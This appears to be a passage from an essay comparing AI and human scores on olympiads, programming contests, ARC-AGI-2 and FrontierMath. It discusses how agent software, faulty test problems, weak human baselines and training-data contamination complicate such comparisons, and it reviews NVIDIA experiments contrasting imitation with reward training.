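A perfect score at the IMO can only tie with the best contestants, but programming contests leave an AI more room to outscore them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system called Ultra-CC that entered the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics while it was taking place. It had the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the contestants. It scored 535.40, while the best contestant scored 498.27 and the gold-medal cutoff was 361.12. Its developers believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best contestant on any problem set from this olympiad.

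After the contest, the researchers ran a more general version of the method on the same problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lead over the best contestant therefore looks real, but at least one run would have finished just behind that contestant.

At the 2025 world final for university programming teams, an AI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported that year. A team combines the abilities of several people, which makes it harder to beat than one person.

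ARC-AGI-2 tests something closer to general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in May 2025 that people averaged 60% on the puzzles and that each had been solved by at least two people. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

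The table compares these results with Cunningham's four grades.

| Test | People's scores | Machine's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | Median 16, best 42 | 42, according to Huawei and Xiaohongshu | All four, but only by tying with the best people |
| IMO 2026 | Median 16, best 42 | 30 (NVIDIA) | Weak |
| Informatics olympiad 2026 | Best 498.27 | 535.40 | Strong |
| University programming final 2025 | Best team 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Strong |
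| ARC-AGI-2 | Average 60% | 92.5% | Weak |

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 Sol made errors less than a fifth as often as the average test-taker. It does not reach the super-strong grade, because at least one person solved each puzzle, so picking the best person for each one would give 100%. We cannot tell from the averages whether the model beat the best individual. The medium grade hardly applies to the olympiads, since there is no sensible way to average 666 proofs.

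The models learned from a vast range of writers, so the people in the table are not exactly the people they imitated. Those writers probably include many who wrote olympiad solutions with more time than contestants have and the chance to polish their work. Beating contestants under time pressure is easier than beating those solution writers.

### One model, several scores

A language model's contest score depends heavily on the software around it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 IMO problems, first in each company's own coding agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps, and then in the researchers' agent, AutoFyn. The same model, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points in its company's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which took it past the gold boundary. Another leading model checked each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed those checks.

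The better agent did not remove every error. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with both agents, but the other models failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs. An agent that helps a model check its work can remove occasional mistakes, but it cannot help much if the model never produces the right idea.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain from repeated review and revision. Its system solved 251 of 304 problems that require proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, compared with 112 in GPT-5.6's official result. The paper also reports full marks at the 2026 IMO for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

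Cline's best result for Kimi K3 on the same six problems was 35. Deedy Das, an investor, had announced that Kimi K3 and three other systems all scored 42. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude had graded Das's test. Given NVIDIA's experience with Problems 3 and 6, people need to check such grades, particularly when a proof is almost right.

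In Cline's unofficial results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for $0.12. These are each model's best scores, so they may overstate what a user would get from one try. Even $17.20 is far less than nine hours of a talented mathematician's time would cost. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's entry was the lightest of three models in its family.

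### Errors in the tests and in the human scores

People who write difficult tests make errors too, even without a contest's time limit. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote to challenge AI. When Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Mathematicians who rarely make mistakes can still write a test in which 42% of the problems are faulty, because a hard problem and its solution contain many steps, and one mistake or ambiguity is enough to spoil them. If an author made an error in 1% of steps and never caught it, a problem with 54 steps would contain at least one error 42% of the time. The 54 steps are only an illustration, since the real number is unknown. Faulty problems also limit how well such a test can measure a machine that is more reliable than the people who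 wrote the problems, which is the obstacle Cunningham described in 2023.

Tests of language understanding have had worse problems with their human scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues criticised claims that machines had overtaken people on popular tests. In several cases, researchers had scored people on a small sample of questions and machines on all of them. Some answer keys were wrong, and it was often unclear how well the researchers had paid or instructed the people. An unmotivated person who misunderstands the task will make many errors that have little to do with ability. Olympiads largely avoid this problem, but ARC-AGI-2's human average of 60% is more vulnerable to it, because its test-takers had not spent years preparing for such puzzles.

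A model may also have seen a problem, or one very like it, during training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had listed as open. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. If specialists can overlook such a match, a company that searches its training data for copies of a test can overlook one too.

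New contests reduce this risk. For example, the models in the AutoFyn experiment had finished training before the 2026 IMO problems appeared. Open problems reduce it further. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that had no known proof in August 2026, and it accepts only proofs that Lean can check. A model that settles one has done what no person had, which in a sense exceeds even the super-strong grade. But the strength of this comparison depends on how hard people had tried. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the Erdős problems that AI had solved by early 2026 were generally regarded as easy targets, some of them minor and solvable with known methods.

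### From contest problems to research

Contest problems have known solutions and roughly known difficulty, and success on them may not carry over even to similar tasks. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests, found that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1% of human participants across its contests. But the publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, where they had to write proofs. That particular gap closed within about a year, but in 2025, judging the models by their final answers alone would have badly overestimated their mathematical reliability.

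Research also requires deciding what to do and judging whether the result is worth anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Nobody gave other researchers the same questions under the same conditions, so there is also no human baseline. Even so, the outcome fits METR's finding that models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. In a contest, the rules define a good answer, and a system can generate hundreds of attempts and keep the best. The agents in the research study could get every program to run and still answer the question badly,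 and no automatic check would have detected this.

### Why these scores don't isolate imitation

The systems in this section also learned from reward, and many had software that checked and revised their work, so their scores cannot show what imitation alone achieved. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME problems suggests how much reward can add.

NVIDIA's experiments come closer than most to separating imitation from training with rewards. Moshkov and colleagues made two specialists from a finished model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They fine-tuned one on about 415,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including proofs, revisions of failed proofs and judgments of other proofs. They trained the other with rewards for proofs that a judging model marked correct, using problems that Nemotron had solved in one to three of four attempts. Each version then worked on the 30 practice problems alone, writing, judging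 and revising its own proofs.

| Points out of 210 | Original model | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs, first round | 34 | 70 | 47 |
| Accepted proofs, all eight rounds | 145 | 147 | 152 |
| Highest-ranked proof for every problem | 162 | 165 | 180 |

In the first round, the imitator earned about twice as many points as the original model and was well ahead of the model trained with reward. It had learned from proofs that another model had revised, and apparently came closer to a finished proof on its first attempt. Its lead disappeared as the other versions had more rounds to correct their work, and the model trained with reward finished ahead.

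This is good evidence that copying can make a reasoner more reliable on a first try, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation. NVIDIA had already trained the original model partly by reinforcement learning. The demonstrator was another AI system, and models had checked its proofs and sent the failures back for revision, so the demonstrations depended on judging as well as proof writing. Each version also judged its own proofs, so the scores mix skill at writing proofs with skill at recognising good ones. When the reward-trained version judged both specialists' first attempts in the practice run of the full system, its own proofs earned slightly more points than the imitator's, 135 against 127.

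A cleaner experiment would train a model only to predict human text, with no later rewards, no solutions selected for correctness and no text by other models. Researchers would then test it on new problems against the people who wrote that text, giving both sides the same number of attempts. Excluding text by other models is getting harder, because the web now contains a lot of writing by models that learned from reward. A model trained today to imitate the internet therefore partly imitates models that other developers have already trained to make fewer mistakes. DeepSeek found text by such models in the data for its own base model.
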